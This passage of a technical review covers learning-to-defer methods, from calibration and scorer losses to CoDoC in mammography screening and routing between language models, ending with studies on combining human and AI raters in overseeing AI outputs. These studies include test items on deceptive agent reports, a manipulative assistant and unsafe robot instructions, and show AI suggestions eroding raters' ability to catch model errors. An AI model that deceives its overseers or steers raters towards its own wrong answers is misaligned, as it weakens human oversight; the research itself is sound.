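The systems have similar errors on CIFAR-100, but the joint softmax deferred about 40% of the images to the expert, while the asymmetric softmax deferred 7%. When the expert could take only 10% of the images, the errors were 42.3%, 27.2% and 22.5%. These networks are small by current standards, and Cao and colleagues did not recalibrate any of them. The asymmetric softmax also has the weakness with many experts described in the previous section.

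### Confidence from language models

A language model's confidence score can come from the probabilities it assigns to each piece of text it generates, or from a figure it states when a prompt asks how sure it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, describes stated confidence as unreliable and sensitive to the wording of the prompt. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore converts the stated figure, a whole number out of 100, into a probability using a function fitted on separate questions. A threshold on that probability then determines whether a person should answer.

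Recent models have smaller calibration errors than the image networks of 2017, but the errors are not always in the same direction. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports errors of 2.4, 3.3 and 5.2 points for models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters that could reason before answering, and 7.3, 6.4 and 5.1 points for the versions that answered at once. Of the models it introduces, only the largest reasoning model was underconfident on average. Errors of this size can reverse a close decision, such as the one on group A in the four-group example.

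The best-calibrated model also may not be the one whose confidence best separates its mistakes from its correct answers. In *Chinese Decision* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters had a higher calibration error than smaller models in the same family but separated the two better. When each model abstained on the 20% of hard decisions it was least sure about, accuracy on the rest was 94.7% for the largest model, 93.2% for the one with 2 billion parameters and 92.5% for the smallest. The paper concludes that the largest is the best choice for deferral by threshold. A team would have to recalibrate that model before comparing its confidence with q(x).

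Some of the gains credited to calibration probably have another source. Kotte's system passes hard search queries from a model with 4 billion parameters to one with 12 billion. It cost 31% less to run than the large model alone, with an F1 score of 0.91 against 0.932. It also cost 10% less than using a threshold on the output's entropy. Kotte attributes most of the benefit to calibration. But the system applies a single tuned threshold to the recalibrated score, and isotonic regression preserves order, so apart from ties, a threshold on the raw score could have deferred the same queries. The advantage over entropy more likely comes from the raw score itself, which measures how far the model's first choice of each word leads its second. Kotte's method also assumes that the large model is equally accurate whichever queries it receives. That was nearly true here, with an F1 score of 0.928 on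 the queries it received and 0.932 on all of them, so estimating q(x) could have added little.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) doesn't need a common scale. It tests a small model that either answers a mathematics question or passes it to a stronger one, depending on a threshold on the small model's confidence. The threshold limits the share of questions that the small model answers wrongly and the stronger one would have got right, which caps the accuracy lost compared with passing on every question. Setting the threshold requires a sample of questions that both models have answered, but no estimate of q(x) for each question. An extra training stage that lowered the small model's confidence in its wrong answers reduced the number of questions it passed on. Accuracy stayed between 82.4% and 82.8%, against 82.6% for the stronger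 model alone. However, a single threshold can't identify questions on which the stronger model is no better.

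## Learning the comparison directly

For a fixed classifier and a fee c, the best rejector defers when q(x) exceeds p(x) by at least c. This rule depends only on the difference between the two probabilities, so a team can train one model, a *scorer*, to predict the difference without estimating p(x) and q(x) separately.

The gap can be simpler than either probability. Suppose blur lowers the network's accuracy and the doctor's by the same amount, so that p = 0.95 − 0.4b and q = 0.90 − 0.4b, where b runs from 0 for a sharp photograph to 1 for a very blurred one. The gap is then always 0.05, so a scorer has to learn only one constant. Two separate models must each learn the effect of blur, and because the gap is so small, a small error in either can reverse the decision.

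A scorer also discards the individual values of p and q. A photograph with both at 0.95 has the same gap as one with both at 0.30, although a clinic might want a second opinion on the latter.

### Difference regression and its relatives

The simplest scorer learns from past cases that have a true label and an expert answer. The training target for each case is

t = 1{h(x) = y} − 1{m = y}.

*Difference regression* trains a model with squared error to predict a target t, which is 1 if only the classifier was right, −1 if only the expert was right, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong. For a given x, the average of t is p(x) − q(x). Training with squared error makes the model's output an estimate of this average, and the system defers when the output is −c or lower.

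The target t is noisy. If the classifier is right on 80% of some kind of photograph, the expert is right on 90%, and their errors are independent, t has a standard deviation of 0.5. It would take about 100 such photographs to get the standard error down to 0.05, which is half the gap between their accuracies. The noise is smaller when the two tend to err on the same photographs. If the expert is right whenever the classifier is, t is −1 on a tenth of the photographs and 0 on the rest, and the standard error with 100 photographs is 0.03.

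When the expert is a model that outputs probabilities, a scorer can learn to predict the expert's highest probability instead. The system subtracts this prediction from the classifier's highest probability and defers when the result falls below a cut-off. Training needs no true labels, so it can use any collection of inputs. But the method uses the expert's confidence in place of q(x), so an overconfident expert will receive too many cases.

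A *two-stage surrogate loss* trains the scorer to make the decision without predicting a probability. "Two-stage" means that the classifier comes first and stays fixed. In the version that Soen and colleagues tested, M is the classifier's highest score, s is the scorer's output, and the loss on a case is

1{h(x) = y} · e^(s − M) + (1{m = y} − c) · e^(M − s).

The first term pushes s down when the classifier was right, and the second pushes it up when the expert was right. Averaged over many cases with the same x, the loss is p·e^(s − M) + (q − c)·e^(M − s), which is smallest at

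s − M = ½ log( (q − c) / p ).

This is positive exactly when q − c > p, so deferring when s > M gives the confidence-comparison rule. However, the fee is part of the training loss. A team can later move the cut-off to defer more or fewer cases, but the scorer ranks cases by the ratio of q − c to p. With c = 0.05, a case with p = 0.20 and q = 0.30 ranks ahead of one with p = 0.80 and q = 0.95, although deferring the second case gains more.

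Mao and colleagues use a loss based on each party's cost. Let C₁ be the classifier's cost on a case (1 if it was wrong, 0 if it was right) and C₂ the expert's, with any fee added. If v is the score for keeping the case minus the score for deferring it, the loss is

C₁ · log(1 + e^v) + C₂ · log(1 + e^(−v)).

At the minimum, e^v is the expert's expected cost divided by the classifier's, so v is negative exactly when the expert is the better choice. At thresholds other than zero, the scorer still ranks cases by the ratio of the two error rates. In the four-group example, this ranking defers D, then B, then C, then A. With 75% of cases deferred, the system is right on 80.75%, compared with 82.5% if it ranks by the difference between the error rates. All these methods have the same best decisions at the fee they were trained for, but only difference regression also targets the best ranking for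 every other deferral rate.

### Density-ratio losses

Soen and colleagues start from the idea of an *ideal distribution*. The network's ideal distribution is the stream of photographs a clinic would see if the ones the network reads well became more common and the ones it reads badly became rarer, with a penalty for moving away from the real stream. Without the penalty, the clinic would see only the network's easiest photographs. A number γ, the *temperature*, sets how strong the penalty is. The doctor has an ideal distribution too.

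A photograph that is more common in the doctor's ideal stream than in the network's should go to the doctor. The system therefore computes a *density ratio*, the photograph's frequency in the network's stream divided by its frequency in the doctor's, and defers when the ratio is below a cut-off. Statisticians use the same kind of ratio to test which of two populations an observation came from.

Soen and colleagues measure the distance between streams by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The ideal stream then multiplies the frequency of each case by e^(−loss/γ), where the loss is the expected loss on that case, and rescales the result to add up to 1. For the network the expected loss is 1 − p, and for the doctor it is 1 − q. Apart from the rescaling, the ratio is

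e^((p − q)/γ).

It rises with p − q, so a cut-off on the ratio is a cut-off on the gap. Soen and colleagues call this comparison Chow's rule, because it has the same form as his rule for rejection, with the expert's expected loss included in the price. For the four groups and γ = 0.5, the figures are:

| Group | p − q | Classifier's weight | Expert's weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.03 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
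| B | −0.10 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| C | +0.10 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 1.22 |
| D | −0.30 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

Without a fee, the cut-off is 1, and the system defers B and D. With a fee of 0.15, the cut-off is e^(−0.15/0.5) = 0.74, and the system defers only D.

A team can't compute these weights from data, because they depend on the expected loss for each x and most photographs appear only once, with one label. Soen and colleagues therefore use a second kind of ideal distribution, over pairs of a case and its label. Its weight for x is the average of e^(−loss/γ) over the possible labels. A team can estimate this average from single labelled cases. With γ = 0.5, a right answer has weight 1 and a wrong answer has weight e^(−2) ≈ 0.135.

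The scorer then learns to tell the two weighted streams apart. Each training case appears once as a member of the classifier's stream, with weight a, and once as a member of the expert's stream, with weight b. With squared error, the loss is

a · (s − 1)² + b · (s + 1)².

For cases with the same x, the best output is (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are the average weights, so a negative score favours the expert. As γ approaches zero, so does the weight on wrong answers, and the best output approaches (p − q)/(p + q).

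This method differs from difference regression in how it treats cases that both parties get wrong. Difference regression gives these cases full weight, and they pull the prediction towards zero. Here each has a total weight of 0.27, compared with 2 for a case that both get right, so they influence the scorer less. But dividing by p + q also moves cases where both parties are weak up the ranking, as in the first two-stage loss.

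When both temperatures are equal, the bound on the system's excess error includes a term that is zero when the input fully determines the label but generally nonzero otherwise. An exact guarantee is available when all mistakes count equally, but each fee then requires its own pair of temperatures. For example, temperatures of 0.5 for the classifier and 0.4 for the expert correspond to a fee of 0.067.

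A team can set the cut-off from the deferral rate it wants by scoring a sample of recent cases and taking the matching percentile. With 5,000 cases and a target of 20%, the cut-off is the 1,000th lowest score. If the doctors can later take only 10%, it becomes the 500th lowest. Setting or changing the cut-off requires no labels, expert answers or new training, and the same procedure works for the other scorers. The cut-off gives the wrong rate if the mix of cases changes, so the team should repeat the procedure regularly.

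### Tests with noisy labels, rare classes and specialists

Soen and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with a plain threshold on the classifier's confidence. They used CIFAR-100 and two medical image sets from MedMNIST, PathMNIST (colon tissue, nine classes) and DermaMNIST (skin lesions, seven classes). The classifier and the expert were both ResNet image networks with 8 to 56 layers, and the expert was usually larger.

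Three versions of the experiment made the task harder. One randomly relabelled some classes in the training data, and another left many classes with only 50 images. In the third, the expert was a specialist that trained on every image in its field but on only 20% of the others. Its field was mammals on CIFAR-100, three tumour-related classes on PathMNIST, and melanoma and moles on DermaMNIST.

Every learned scorer had the same small network architecture. Its only inputs were the classifier's ten highest probabilities, the entropy of the classifier's output (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are), and the predicted class. The scorers trained on clean, held-out images. Soen and colleagues repeated this training 11 times with the same classifier and expert, so the reported spread does not include variation from training those two networks.

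On clean data the methods performed similarly. On a CIFAR-100 pair with a 32-layer expert and half of the images deferred, the two-stage loss scored 66.7% and all the other methods scored between 67.9% and 68.2%. Deferring at random gave 64.3%.

The differences were biggest with specialist experts, as in a new version of the 2023 dog test on ImageNet. The generalist expert's training set included all of the non-dog pictures, and the dog specialist's included 4% of them. The classifier alone was right on 67.57% of the test pictures, the generalist on 70.79%, and the dog specialist on 43.07%. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system in per cent.

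| Method | Generalist, 50% deferred | Specialist, 25% deferred | Specialist, 50% deferred | Specialist, 75% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deferral | 69.2 | 61.5 | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| Classifier confidence only | 70.9 | 63.7 | 56.9 | 48.3 |
| Two-stage loss | 70.3 | 62.1 | 54.4 | 47.4 |
| Expert's top probability | 71.0 | 65.3 | 59.5 | 52.3 |
| Difference regression | 71.0 | 66.1 | 61.2 | 53.9 |
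| Density-ratio loss | 71.0 | 66.5 | 61.6 | 54.3 |

With the generalist, ignoring the expert's strengths had almost no effect. With the specialist, thresholding the classifier's confidence scored 4.7 points below the density-ratio loss at a 50% deferral rate and did worse than random deferral at 75%.

Every specialist figure in the table is also below the classifier's own 67.57%. Dogs make up about 12% of ImageNet's classes, so a system that defers a quarter of the pictures must send the specialist many pictures of other things, which it classifies badly. If dogs are 12% of the test pictures too, the figures imply that the specialist is right on about 79% of the dogs and the classifier on about 71%. Deferring only the dogs would then add about one percentage point to overall accuracy. The test measures how well each method ranks the pictures, but a clinic in this position should defer far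 fewer cases or none.

Difference regression performed well in most settings. It beat the density-ratio losses on CIFAR-100 with rare classes and on DermaMNIST with the specialist. On DermaMNIST, with half the images deferred, it scored 76.4%, against 76.1% for the density-ratio losses and 73.5% for the two-stage loss. Random deferral scored 74.2%, so the two-stage loss chose cases worse than chance. But on PathMNIST with the specialist, difference regression did not improve on the classifier's own 85.0% at any of the seven deferral rates tested, from 5% to 75%. The best density-ratio version reached 87.1% when 20% or 25% of the images were deferred, and predicting the expert's top probability did equally well. Soen and colleagues suggest that difference regression overfitted.

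They designed the density-ratio losses themselves, and they claim robustness across settings rather than the best result in each. Some of the method's results depend on choices that should make little difference in theory. Replacing the squared loss with a logistic loss should leave the best ranking nearly unchanged, but the logistic version did consistently worse and varied much more between runs. On ImageNet with the dog specialist, the versions that match the exact guarantee reached between 57.3% and 59.3% at a 50% deferral rate, compared with 61.6% for the version in the table.

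The version in the table also uses the expert's full probabilities to calculate its weights. A doctor who gives only a grade doesn't provide these probabilities, so a clinic might see results closer to those of the weaker versions, which use only whether each answer was right or wrong.

### CoDoC: a score and past decisions

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023) describes CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a deferral system for hospitals that can't modify or inspect their diagnostic model. CoDoC takes the model's confidence score, a single number z, but not the image, and decides whether to use the model's diagnosis or send the case to the usual clinical process. To train it, a hospital needs the score, the clinicians' decision, and the true diagnosis for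 each past case.

A setting λ between 0 and 1 determines how much CoDoC values sensitivity (the share of cancers found) over specificity. Take a score below the model's cut-off, where the model's verdict is "no cancer". Deferring can change the outcome only if the clinicians recall the patient for further tests, which is good if she has cancer and bad if she doesn't. CoDoC therefore defers when

λ · P(z, recall | cancer) > (1 − λ) · P(z, recall | no cancer).

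Above the cut-off, the model's verdict is "cancer", so the comparison concerns the patients whom the clinicians would clear.

Suppose that a band of scores just below the cut-off contains 3% of all cancers and 10% of healthy women, and that clinicians would recall two thirds of those cancers and 5% of those healthy women. Deferring the band would then catch 2% of all cancers and recall 0.5% of healthy women. With λ = 0.5, CoDoC compares these two percentages directly and defers the band. A band of very low scores might contain 1% of cancers, with a fifth recalled, and 60% of healthy women, with 3% recalled. Deferring it would catch 0.2% of cancers and recall 1.8% of healthy women, so CoDoC leaves those cases to the model.

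This is the confidence-comparison rule with unequal costs and with the score in place of x. Because the rule uses only the score, it handles any two women with the same score the same way, even if one has dense breast tissue that clinicians find hard to read.

Cancers are rare, which makes the rule hard to learn. Only 243 of the 12,169 training cases for the UK test were cancers. A direct search for the best upper and lower cut-offs finds many pairs that perform equally well on so few cancers but may perform very differently on new patients. Dvijotham and colleagues instead estimate smooth distributions of the scores and defer wherever the inequality holds. They use separate cases to choose how much to smooth.

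The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, of whom 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In UK screening, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
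| CoDoC, deferring to two readers, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

When tuned for specificity, CoDoC avoided about 200 false alarms among the roughly 25,400 women without cancer. The paper reports a 25% cut in false positives and a 66% cut in clinicians' workload, although the specificities in the table imply that false positives fell by closer to a fifth. When tuned for sensitivity, CoDoC found about 14 more cancers than the two readers but raised about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues still count its specificity as no worse, because their test allows a drop of up to five percentage points.

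CoDoC also helped with some other diagnostic systems. On a US dataset with a different model, it kept the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, though the test set contained only about 30 cancers. In tuberculosis screening with five commercial systems, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of them. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule based on the score could have helped significantly. A hospital can check this on its own records before it buys or builds anything.

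All of these results come from old records. No clinician received a case that CoDoC had deferred, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The results therefore can't show whether clinicians' accuracy would change if they were told that CoDoC had deferred a case to them.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies a similar design to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at early fibrosis. A separate decision model chose between them, which reduced radiologist assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%.

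### Several experts

With several experts, the system picks the option with the highest estimated accuracy after subtracting its fee. Suppose the classifier, a small model with no fee, is 70% likely to answer a question correctly, a medium model with a fee of 0.04 is 80% likely, and a large model with a fee of 0.20 is 92% likely. The net figures are 0.70, 0.76 and 0.72, so the medium model answers. On a harder question with accuracies of 30%, 45% and 90%, the net figures are 0.30, 0.41 and 0.70, so the large model answers.

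A scorer for several experts needs one output per option. Mao and colleagues extend their two-stage loss to such scorers, but their guarantee for three or more options assumes that at most one option is right on any case. This assumption fits specialists with separate fields better than a group of models that all get the easy questions right. On four image datasets, with three experts that each had their own field, the loss from Mao and colleagues gave accuracy 0.2 to 0.8 points higher than a two-stage loss from 2023.

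Experts' errors are often related, and Montreuil and colleagues use this to estimate accuracy when some answers are missing. They choose as a reference one expert who has answered every training case. For each other option, the model learns two error rates, one for cases where the reference is right and one for cases where it is wrong. In their example, the reference is wrong on 20% of cases, and another option is wrong 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. The option's overall error rate is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. At deployment, the system predicts all three rates from x, before anyone has answered. Training cases without the other option's answers still improve the estimate of the reference's error rate.

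If consulting another expert costs little, a system need not pick only one. Verma and colleagues use the estimated accuracies to choose a small group of experts, whose size varies from case to case. They do this with conformal inference, which uses held-out cases to build sets with a chosen probability of containing the right answer.

### Routing between language models

Language models suit these methods well because teams rarely retrain them. Expert answers are also easier to collect from models than from doctors, because every model can answer every training question for the price of the computation.

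Often one model is the best choice for most questions, a problem that Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026) call expert imbalance in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*. If a large model is the right choice for 90% of questions, a router that always picks it is right 90% of the time, and training may produce such a router. Cheap or specialised models then go unused, so the system does little better than the large model alone and saves little money.

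The training signal for choosing a cheap model can also be weak. Cortes and colleagues define a model's cost as its error plus its fee, give it a reward of 1 minus that cost, and convert the rewards for each question into shares. Suppose a large model with a fee of 0.20 and a small one with a fee of 0.01 both answer correctly. Ignoring the rescaling that keeps costs between 0 and 1, their rewards are 0.80 and 0.99, so their shares are 45% and 55%. The small model's share is only slightly larger, although it is clearly the better choice.

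Cortes and colleagues object to the usual remedy of giving rare examples more weight, because it changes the distribution the system learns from and would mix artificial costs with the problem's real ones. Their method, MILD, gives each expert a separate *margin*. During training, an expert's score must beat the others by at least its margin to avoid a penalty, so a rarely chosen expert can get a wider margin than a common one. They prove bounds on the router's error, which show that wider margins help the router generalise but are harder to satisfy on the training data.

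MILD was tested on four image datasets and on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. On MMLU, the router could choose among several language models, including two small ones with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. When trained with the 2023 two-stage loss, the router overused the general-purpose models that need more computation, while with MILD it sent suitable questions to the small ones and reduced the total computation.

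MMLU has an answer key, so it is easy to mark each model's past answers right or wrong. Many requests to language models have no key, and a team routing them must first decide who or what will mark the answers. The large model can't mark its own answers, for the same reason that one doctor's grade can't serve as both the true label and the expert's answer.

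## The rule in the oversight of AI outputs

When a language model's answer has no answer key, people ("human raters") or, increasingly, other models ("AI raters") have to judge it. Developers use these judgements to train and evaluate models and to look for harmful behaviour. If both kinds of rater can judge an answer, developers need a rule for whose judgement counts. This is deferral with the AI rater as the classifier and the human raters as the expert. For example, in *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a router that sends each piece of preference data to either a person or a language model.

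### Fact-checking with a threshold

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a one-sided threshold at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users, and the task was to say whether each was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers judged every sentence, and their majority verdict served as the true label.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence and gives a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the classifier confidence. The human raters were 475 people from an online recruitment service, who could also search the web. An average of about 5.5 people judged each sentence, and their majority vote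 decided the verdict.

The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the human majority on 80.6%. The system used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and the human verdict otherwise, and was right on 89.3%. It deferred 280 sentences. The overall figures imply the first row of this table:

| AI rater's confidence | Sentences | AI rater | Human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.3% | 82.2% |
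| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |

On the sentences the AI was unsure about, its accuracy fell by 32 points and the humans' by only 11. Low p(x) therefore coincided with low p(x) − q(x), which is the condition for a threshold on p(x) to work. Jain and colleagues asked the raters how sure they were but did not use their answers. They also chose the threshold on the same 1,918 sentences, which makes 89.3% a little optimistic, though a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone.

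They then tested whether the AI could help people with the deferred sentences. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of its output, and only one of the nine forms of assistance raised accuracy significantly. Raters who saw the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters. They did better than unaided raters where the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse where it was wrong. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time where the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong.

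Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only condition with more raters. Combining the raters' majority verdicts with the threshold raised the system's accuracy to 91.3%, though some of that gain may come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. Individually, these raters were right on 75.1% of the deferred sentences, and unaided raters from the same pool reached 74.1% in a later round.

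By that later round, assistance no longer helped. The system scored 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who were shown evidence. Showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the deferred sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

### A wider range of tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for the same effect on 1,886 questions from nine datasets. The questions covered specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long texts and detecting deceptive AI assistants. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence, and 420 people supplied the human answers. Xu and colleagues dropped 300 questions that the model almost always got right, used 40% of the rest for calibration and setting thresholds, and tested the rules on the remaining 952.

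The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the human majority on 49.9%. The best rules reached 69.3%, about four more right answers than the model alone. One of them deferred only when the model's confidence was below a threshold and no higher than the humans'. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the study was far too small to tell a gain of 0.4 points from chance.

The gain was limited partly because the model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions, so an oracle router would have reached about 78%. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to those questions. On the 122 test questions where it was least confident, the model was right on 37.7% and the human majority on 35.2%, so these questions were about as hard for people as for the model. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, people were 11 points ahead on the low-confidence sentences.

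The mistakes of people and the model differed most on two of the three deception datasets, where the rater reads a conversation or a record of an agent's work and decides whether the assistant behaved suspiciously. People noticed an assistant steering a user towards revealing a researcher's email address, while the model detected suspicious links that people missed. But the model's confidence did not indicate which kind of case it was rating. Xu and colleagues tried 39 confidence measures, with and without recalibration, and on the deception tasks all of them had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance.

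### The oracle gap

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran the largest of the three studies, with 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Raters had to decide, for instance, whether a trading agent's report to its manager was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. In total, 416 people gave 35,613 judgements, and the most common answer among three raters counted as the human answer. The AI raters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

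Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and the unaided humans on 62.5%, but often on different ones:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Humans wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

An oracle router fails only in the bottom right cell, so its accuracy is 78.0%. A real router can affect the result only on the 28.2% of questions where exactly one of the two is right. Always using Sonnet makes the right choice on 55% of these, so a router is useful only if it does better than that. If it chose correctly on 70% of them, the system would be right on 69.5% of all questions.

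Shi and colleagues tested three kinds of rule for choosing between the AI's answer and the humans' answer. The first picks the answer with the higher confidence. The second applies a one-sided threshold to the model's confidence. The third fits two small models that use both confidence scores to predict whether the AI is right and whether the humans are right, then picks the source with the higher prediction. They tested these rules on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, recalibration method, and pairing of a model with a group of raters. Even when they kept only the rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

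That baseline is demanding, because a team can't know in advance whether the people or the model will do better on a given dataset. Against one fixed model, with all 3,163 test questions pooled, the rules look slightly better:

| Who decides | Paired with Sonnet | Paired with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 67.0% | 64.9% |
| Unaided humans alone | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Higher confidence | 67.9% | 65.7% |
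| Threshold on the model's confidence | 67.8% | 65.1% |
| Two correctness predictors | 68.0% | 64.9% |
| Oracle router | 79.1% | 78.1% |

The best rule gained about one point over Sonnet, while the oracle would gain 12. In this table, both the comparison and the correctness predictors measured human confidence by the agreement among the three raters. A working system would lack this advantage, because the agreement is known only after the raters have answered.

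### Why the routers miss it

A score that identified all of the model's errors would close the whole gap without any information about the humans, because deferring a question the model gets wrong can't do harm. Real scores are far from perfect. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini.

The table of right and wrong answers shows why this leads to such small gains. Humans correct 36.7% of Sonnet's mistakes, but they are also wrong on 23.7% of the questions Sonnet gets right. If human accuracy depends only on whether Sonnet is right, deferring a question raises expected accuracy only when Sonnet's chance of being wrong is above 39%. Sonnet's average error rate is 35%. Suppose the system defers a fifth of the questions, chosen by a confidence score, and Sonnet is wrong on half of them. For every 100 questions, humans then correct 3.7 mistakes and replace 2.4 right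 answers with wrong ones, so accuracy rises by 1.3 points. The rules in the study produced similarly small gains.

On 39 unsafe household tasks, Sonnet was fully confident and wrong, giving the same incorrect answer all five times, while the humans answered correctly. The comparison rule kept the model's answer in a tie, so it missed all 39 corrections. Recalibration can't separate these questions from ones that Sonnet gets right every time.

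The humans' confidence, measured by agreement among raters, was even less informative, with an AUROC of 0.64. Shi and colleagues also trained an expert-error predictor, a model that predicts from the question whether a person will answer it correctly. They had only a few hundred questions to train it on, and on the earlier study's questions its AUROC was 0.61 overall and 0.52 on knowledge questions. With estimates of q(x) this weak, the comparison is little more than a threshold on p(x).

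Some of the learned rules sent all or nearly all of the questions to one side. With Gemini, the two correctness predictors chose the model on every question and so missed all 418 available human corrections. Shi and colleagues also tried a form of difference regression with a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, using the model's internal state to predict the humans' advantage before anyone had answered. This rule sent 95.8% of about 3,150 questions to the humans and got only 13 more right than the humans alone.

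### Assistance and the unchanging expert

The confidence-comparison rule assumes that q(x) describes the person who will receive the deferred case. Shi and colleagues tested how help affects that person's accuracy. In one condition, raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But the raters became more like Sonnet, as their accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions it got right and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions it got wrong.

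With these figures, the oracle's accuracy falls from 78.0% to about 72.4%. In the example with 20 deferred questions, the humans now correct 2.1 mistakes and change 1.6 right answers to wrong ones, so the gain shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.4. The measured gain of the higher-confidence rule over Sonnet shrank similarly, from 0.9 points with unaided raters to 0.4 with assisted ones.

In one question, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and admitted to its manager that it had considered them. Its report was not deceptive according to the answer key, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's suggestions favoured "deceptive", and all three assisted raters chose that answer, though with less confidence than the unaided raters. Sonnet's own confidence was low enough that a threshold rule would have deferred the question, so the system would have been right with unaided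 raters and wrong with assisted ones.

In another condition, Gemini split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Human accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, though overall accuracy rose to 64.5%. The effect on the combined system was unclear. The higher-confidence rule beat Gemini by 1.3 points with assisted raters and by 0.9 with unaided ones, but a separate analysis of individual raters put the assisted system 0.5 points behind the unaided one, with a margin of error that included zero.

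Shi and colleagues collected data for the conditions in separate rounds and can't show that they assigned raters at random, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the change. Xu and colleagues found a weaker version of the pattern. Showing raters the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, raters still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

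The assumption that the expert does not change therefore fails in two ways, through practice and through assistance. Practice raised the fact-checkers' individual accuracy on the deferred sentences from 67.3% to 74.1%. An estimate of q(x) from the early round would have been out of date, but the rule would still have deferred, because both figures are above the AI rater's 60.5%. The effect of assistance is harder to detect. A team that monitored only the raters' average accuracy would have seen a change of 0.8 points with Sonnet's suggestions, while the raters lost nearly half of their ability to correct the model.

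Methods that track a changing expert, such as those of Mou and colleagues and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, require feedback on whether the expert's earlier answers were right. But in oversight, people give the judgements because nobody has a better source, and Jain and colleagues expect trustworthy labels to become harder to collect as models improve.

### How much of the gap is within reach

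Shi and colleagues see the gap between current systems and the oracle as a large opportunity, and closing it as an engineering problem. Their best evidence is that people add something a second model doesn't. The correlation between right answers was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini but only 0.41 between the humans and a model. An oracle choosing between the two models would have been right on 74.9% of the test questions, three to four percentage points less than an oracle choosing between a model and the humans.

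A router could also detect some of the situations in which the humans do better than Sonnet. On a group of household-robot tasks where Sonnet accepted the instruction and the humans refused, the humans were right 48 times and Sonnet 15 times. When Sonnet called a report about insider trading deceptive and the humans disagreed, the humans were right 31 times and Sonnet 4 times. In a dataset about cultural knowledge, each question has several proposed answers to mark true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one answer true and the humans disagreed, the humans were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. Deferring to the humans in all three situations would have produced 133 more right answers, or about 3.4 points if these counts cover the full set of questions.

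That estimate relies on hindsight. The cultural questions account for more than half of the estimated gain, and 93% of them have exactly one true answer, so telling Sonnet this in the prompt might have recovered much of the gain without any human. Patterns from one study may also not hold in the next. Shi and colleagues gave a language model routing instructions based on the patterns that Xu and colleagues had found, and following its choices was about one point less accurate than using the AI alone.

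The oracle's 78.0% is a generous upper limit because it counts lucky guesses, as in the earlier example where both parties guessed between two labels. One dataset comes close to that situation. It asks which of two replies a user preferred, but the raters did not see the earlier conversation that the user had seen. On its test questions, Sonnet was right 53.4% of the time and the humans 46.1%. This dataset supplies about 70 of the 383 test questions on which only the humans were right, and many of those 70 were probably lucky guesses.

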